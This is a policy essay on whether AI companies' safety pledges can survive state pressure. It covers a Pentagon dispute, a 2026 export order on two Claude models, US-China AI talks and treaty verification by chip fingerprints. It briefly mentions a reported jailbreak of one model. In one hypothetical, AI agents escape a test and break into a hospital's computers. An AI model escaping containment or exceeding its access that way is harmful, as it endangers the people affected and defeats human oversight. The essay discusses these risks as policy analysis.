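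Thayer (2026) makes a serious case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier of critical technology shouldn't keep control over lawful military uses of it. Unlike a chief executive, an elected government answers to voters for how it fights. This is a good argument for buying from another supplier, which Amodei had offered to help with, but a much weaker one for telling every military contractor in the country to stop dealing with Anthropic.

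Anthropic's usefulness to the government may have protected it better than the courts did. In April 2026, officials were discussing how to use its new Mythos model to defend computer systems, weeks after calling the company a danger. A smaller developer, with nothing the government wanted, would have had less bargaining power.

A foreign government would learn from this that an American company can refuse its own government, sue it and partly win. But it could infer little from the refusal about what the American military will do with AI.

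### The June export order

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff, according to *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026). The order came three and a half months after the administration tried to get Claude without limits. It relied on export controls, which can treat showing a technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Anthropic then disabled the models for all its customers. Presumably it had no quick way to establish each user's nationality.

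Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards, and that the jailbreak had revealed only minor software vulnerabilities (quoted in part in Eastman, 2026, *U.S. Orders Anthropic to Disable Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*). The company complied with the order but disputed the reason for it. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Later restrictions on an OpenAI model suggest that the government's concern went beyond one company it had quarrelled with.

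Anthropic had never promised to keep its models available, so the order didn't override a safety pledge. It was closer to a safety measure that the company thought unnecessary. But it shows that a liberal state can act without waiting for new legislation. The administration had no frontier-AI statute to use, yet it removed two leading models from sale almost at once. Companies also have little chance of a quick appeal, because the 2018 export control law exempts most such decisions from the usual kind of judicial review.

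This kind of power is a poor substitute for an enforceable pledge, because developers had no published test for what would trigger the order or end it. The power is also aimed at foreigners. The Chinese government could reasonably have read the order as an attempt to keep a strong model from Chinese users, since the order did not limit what American agencies could do with the same model.

### Is there a Chinese case?

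There is no publicly documented case of a Chinese AI company refusing a state demand because of a safety pledge, or of Chinese officials ordering a company to break one. Officials may still apply pressure, since a refusal would probably stay private. Chinese law also prevents companies from challenging acts of state in defence and foreign affairs in the administrative courts.

DeepSeek offers a partial comparison with Anthropic, whose ban survived a very public dispute. The licence for DeepSeek's early models prohibited military use "in any way", but in January 2025 the company released its R1 model under a standard open-source licence without that clause. The following month, the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's technology, and Reuters later found mentions of DeepSeek in procurement documents from the Chinese armed forces. Nothing public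 shows that officials asked for the licence change, and DeepSeek may simply have wanted a licence that developers everywhere already knew. There was no visible dispute over the change, and an outsider can't tell whether pressure or convenience explains why DeepSeek's ban disappeared while Anthropic's survived.

Meta's experience shows that a licence does little to restrain a foreign army. Its terms forbade military use of its Llama models, which anyone could download. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for intelligence work. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it couldn't take the model back. Within days it announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Meta may already have been preparing this decision, but the timing made it look like a response to the Chinese researchers'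 breach.

The nearest Chinese parallel for how a government treats a company that criticises it comes from finance. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, gave a speech attacking financial regulators. Ten days later regulators halted what would have been the largest stock market launch in history, that of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled. Ant reorganised its business as the regulators wished and didn't sue, whereas Anthropic sued within a week of receiving its designation. Both governments hurt a company whose leader had embarrassed them, and the main difference was that the US government then had to justify its action to a judge.

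### The robot makers' promise

One pledge has had signatories in both the United States and China for four years. In October 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics of the United States and Unitree of China, published an open letter about robots that can walk around and do many jobs. They promised not to weaponise these robots or the software behind them, and not to help anyone else do so. They also promised to review customers' planned uses "when possible", and to look into technical features that could reduce the risk of weaponisation. They added that they did not object to the technologies that governments already used for defence and policing.

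In May 2024 Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back at a joint exercise between the Chinese and Cambodian armies. It looked like a Unitree model. Unitree has said it doesn't sell to the Chinese military, and no public document contradicts this. Its cheaper robot dogs cost under $3,000 and are on general sale, so the army or a contractor could have bought one through a reseller and added the rifle. In May 2025 members of the US Congress asked for an investigation into the company's military links, which they had an obvious interest in finding.

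Buyers in other countries seem to have armed Unitree robots too. In 2023 American marines fired an anti-tank rocket launcher from a robot reportedly made by Unitree. At a Russian arms fair in August 2022, before the pledge, a company exhibited what appeared to be another Unitree robot carrying a grenade launcher. There seems to be no public report of an armed Boston Dynamics robot in military service since the pledge. Its robots cost far more and its terms of sale forbid arming them, so it has fewer customers and a better idea of who they are.

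On the public evidence, the buyers armed the robots, their governments approved, and the makers at most failed to prevent it. Unitree may have kept its promise not to weaponise its own robots. Its promise to review customers meant almost nothing for a product that people can order online, and because it applied only "when possible", nobody could say that Unitree had broken it.

The pledge also had no effect on firms that hadn't signed. Ghost Robotics, an American maker of similar machines, has sold them to the military for years, and a partner displayed one with a rifle in 2021. An army that wants an armed robot can buy from a willing maker or adapt an unwilling maker's product. AI models that anyone can download can also be adapted against their maker's wishes, as Llama was. A company that runs its model on its own computers has more control, because it can cut off a customer if it can see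 what the customer is doing.

### "We will if they will"

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, each said that they would slow down or pause if others verifiably did the same. At Davos in January, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one, and he said he thought so. Only Anthropic has included the offer in a company policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy.

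Almost every important term in these offers is undefined. A pause could mean that a company stops training larger models, stops releasing them, or stops using AI to do AI research, which it can do without training a large model. "Others" could mean three American competitors or every laboratory in the world, including military ones. Nobody has said what would start the pause, how long it would last, who would verify it, or how certain they would have to be. A company could therefore repeat the offer for years without ever having to pause.

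Even if the offers are sincere, it can still be rational for everyone to keep racing. In an invented example, a company most values a pause that everyone joins, at 10. It values racing while the others pause at 8, a race that everyone joins at 4, and pausing while somebody else races at 0. If q is the chance that all its competitors pause, pausing is worth 10q to the company and racing is worth 8q + 4(1 − q), so it should pause only if q is more than two thirds.

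The company should pause if it has a single competitor that is 90% likely to pause. If it has four competitors, each 90% likely to pause independently of the rest, the chance that all four pause is about 66%, which is slightly too low for the company to pause. If inspections raised its confidence in each competitor to 95%, that chance would rise to 81% and the company would pause. Verification could therefore matter a great deal even among companies that all want to stop, and it matters more as the number of competitors grows. If racing while others pause were worth 12 instead of 8, the company would not pause however confident it was in its competitors, and the agreement would need penalties as well.

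Amodei said at Davos that he and Hassabis could probably reach an agreement, and that the obstacle was foreign adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace. Antitrust law makes even an agreement between domestic companies risky.

Without pausing before its competitors do, a company could publish the terms on which it would pause: which developers would have to join, what activity would stop, for how long, and whose inspectors it would admit. This would take little effort and would give competitors something definite to accept or refuse. None of the three seems to have done this in any detail, which is a reason to treat their offers, for now, as statements of opinion.

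### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Companies can't inspect their foreign rivals, so a pause across borders would need governments. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the next round is due in November. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

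The summit produced no rule binding on either country. In *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, Mills (2026) quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as confirming "no specific new AI developments". Trump said he would leave AI regulation where it was. Xi said that AI must stay under human control, but his statement did not commit China to anything. The two leaders planned to meet twice more before the end of the year, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

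An incident channel could still be useful. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Chinese officials might at first think the American government had attacked. A quick and believable message could prevent retaliation. But the channel would work only if the other side answered. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart.

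It isn't obvious which officials should handle talks on AI between the United States and China. The two governments held their first official talks on the subject in Geneva in May 2024. The White House and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. In 2026 the subject moved to the trade negotiators. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the discussions before the summit as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. Trade officials have the authority to strike deals, but they can also trade a safety measure for something else, and the same summit dealt with tariffs and coal.

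In the United States, the officials who know most about models have little authority. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models mostly by agreement with their developers. California's attorney general can fine a company for ignoring its safety framework but can't negotiate with China. Authority is similarly split in China, where the internet regulator can stop a service but the industry ministry's academy tests models for safety. If Chinese diplomats made a promise about testing, an American delegation couldn't be sure that the regulator would comply, and the Chinese would have similar doubts about whether Congress, the courts and the next president would uphold an American promise.

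### Four ways to bind a rival

Governments could try to make pledges hold across the rivalry in at least four ways, which differ most in who would notice a breach.

| Arrangement | Who detects a breach | Who punishes it | What stops state override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel pledges | Employees, journalists, the home government | The home government, courts, customers | Only institutions in the home country |
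| National laws, with mutual recognition of tests | Testers in the home country | The home regulator, or a partner that stops accepting its tests | The partner's threat to stop accepting them |
| Conditions on market access | The importing country's regulator | The same regulator, by fines or exclusion | The home government can't waive a foreign rule, but it can retaliate |
| Treaty with verification | Inspectors and monitoring equipment | The other governments | Withdrawal is possible but hard to hide |

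### Parallel pledges and the Manchester Compact

With parallel pledges, companies or governments on both sides make similar promises, and each side is responsible for keeping its own. The Seoul commitments and the robot makers' letter both worked this way. Such pledges can be agreed quickly, but rivals have almost no way to check whether they are kept. The worst precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which was a treaty but had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people.

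Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would probably begin as a parallel pledge between governments. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on it during Britain's 2027 presidency. It would call for incident reports, independent safety checks and the ability for people to intervene in AI systems, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The Cabinet Office announced in *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) that G20 leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027.

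The great advantage of a G20 compact is that the United States and China both belong to the G20, while China wasn't part of the governments' agreements at Seoul. Its weakness is that G20 leaders decide by consensus and their declarations aren't legally binding. A text that Trump and Xi could both sign would probably be vague about who performs the independent checks, the part that would matter most to a rival. If the compact let experts from one country see the results of another's checks, it would be a real advance on Seoul.

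Britain may also have weakened its bargaining position. It will seek the international agreement before passing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Companies in Britain now have less reason to fear legislation soon, and the government has no working domestic system to offer as a model.

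Koopman (2026) reports in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* that Burnham has argued governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI. Hegseth said much the same to Anthropic. A compact that puts governments in charge doesn't prevent them from overriding companies' safety pledges unless it also limits what they may ask of companies.

### Laws with mutual recognition of tests

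Each country could instead require safety tests by law and accept the other's results. American and European medicines regulators have relied on each other's factory inspections since 2019, which saves them both work. An AI company would pass one set of tests at home and use the certificate abroad. If one government excused a favoured company from testing, the other might stop accepting certificates from any company in that country.

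Aviation shows how this threat works. For decades most countries largely accepted the judgement of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on whether American aircraft were safe. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day, and many other countries followed before the FAA did so on 13 March. It emerged that the FAA had left much of the certification to Boeing employees. Other regulators then carried out their own reviews, and China took a year longer than the FAA to clear the aircraft. The FAA had been too lenient with an important national company, and foreign regulators penalised both, but only after the two crashes had killed 346 people.

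The United States and China have no common tests whose results both could recognise. No American regulator would adopt China's tests for political content, and each side suspects the other's testers. In September 2025 the American centre reported that DeepSeek's models were far easier to manipulate than American ones, and the commerce secretary used the findings to warn against relying on foreign AI. The findings may well have been accurate, but after that warning a Chinese company would be unlikely to volunteer for more American tests.

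Most leading Chinese models can be downloaded, so American testers can repeat a Chinese test without anyone's permission. The academy would need access through the developer or a neutral laboratory to repeat a test on a closed American model. Both countries could therefore start by running an agreed test on the same open model, such as whether it helps with biological weapons, and comparing their results. That would show whether their testers measure the same thing without requiring either side to reveal a secret.

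### Conditions on market access

A country can also refuse to admit a model unless its developer keeps certain promises. As with the EU's rules, the developer's own government can't waive these conditions.

The United States and China have little market access left to withhold from each other's AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their leading models in mainland China, and American agencies have been restricting Chinese models. Conditions on access would have to come from places where both countries' companies want to sell, such as Europe, India, Brazil and the Gulf states. If several of them required the same tests, American and Chinese developers would face the same demand, and neither would have it enforced by the other's government. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used trade in a related way by restricting it with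 countries that didn't join.

The gaps in the EU's reach would remain, since importing countries couldn't control models that developers use only internally or that armies use at home, and would have little control over an open model once people had downloaded it. A government that considers AI vital to its security might threaten tariffs on a country that excludes its companies.

### A treaty with verification

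Only a treaty with inspections would let one rival look for breaches inside the other. Most proposals for such inspections rely on the fact that training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. In a scheme Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors could repeat a small part of the run and check that the fingerprints matched. They would learn how much computing the run had used and whether it followed the rules, ideally without taking away the model.

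Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. If a forbidden training run used 1% of a country's chips, a random check of 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, because the chance of missing every time is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This assumes that inspectors have a complete list of the country's chips. If the run used only unlisted chips, inspectors could check every chip on the list and find nothing. American prosecutors have already brought cases over chips smuggled into China, and China makes a growing number of its own.

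No single method of verifying an AI agreement is likely to be enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) identifies six largely independent approaches that countries could eventually use. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblower programmes. A country trying to cheat would have to defeat several at once. But the paper also finds that engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the technology. It adds that the technology needs safeguards against abuse, because equipment that can monitor a rival's data centres could also help a government control its own companies.

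Human methods of verification, such as whistleblowing and staff interviews, are available sooner but depend heavily on the type of state. An engineer in California who reports a secret training run has some legal protection and access to a free press, while an engineer in Beijing who told foreign inspectors about one might be charged with revealing state secrets. A fair treaty would have to rely more on monitoring equipment in China or require both countries to let inspectors interview staff privately, which would be hard for either to accept.

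Even perfect detection wouldn't stop a government from changing its mind. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping the main limits in the 2015 nuclear agreement, and the United States still left it in 2018. But a treaty can make such a decision visible to rivals. A government that wants its companies to break the rules has to withdraw, expel the inspectors or be caught, and its rival then knows that its own companies are free to resume development. How useful that warning is depends on how quickly the first government's companies can act. Building a nuclear arsenal takes years, while a developer with the chips already in place could restart a paused training run the same day.
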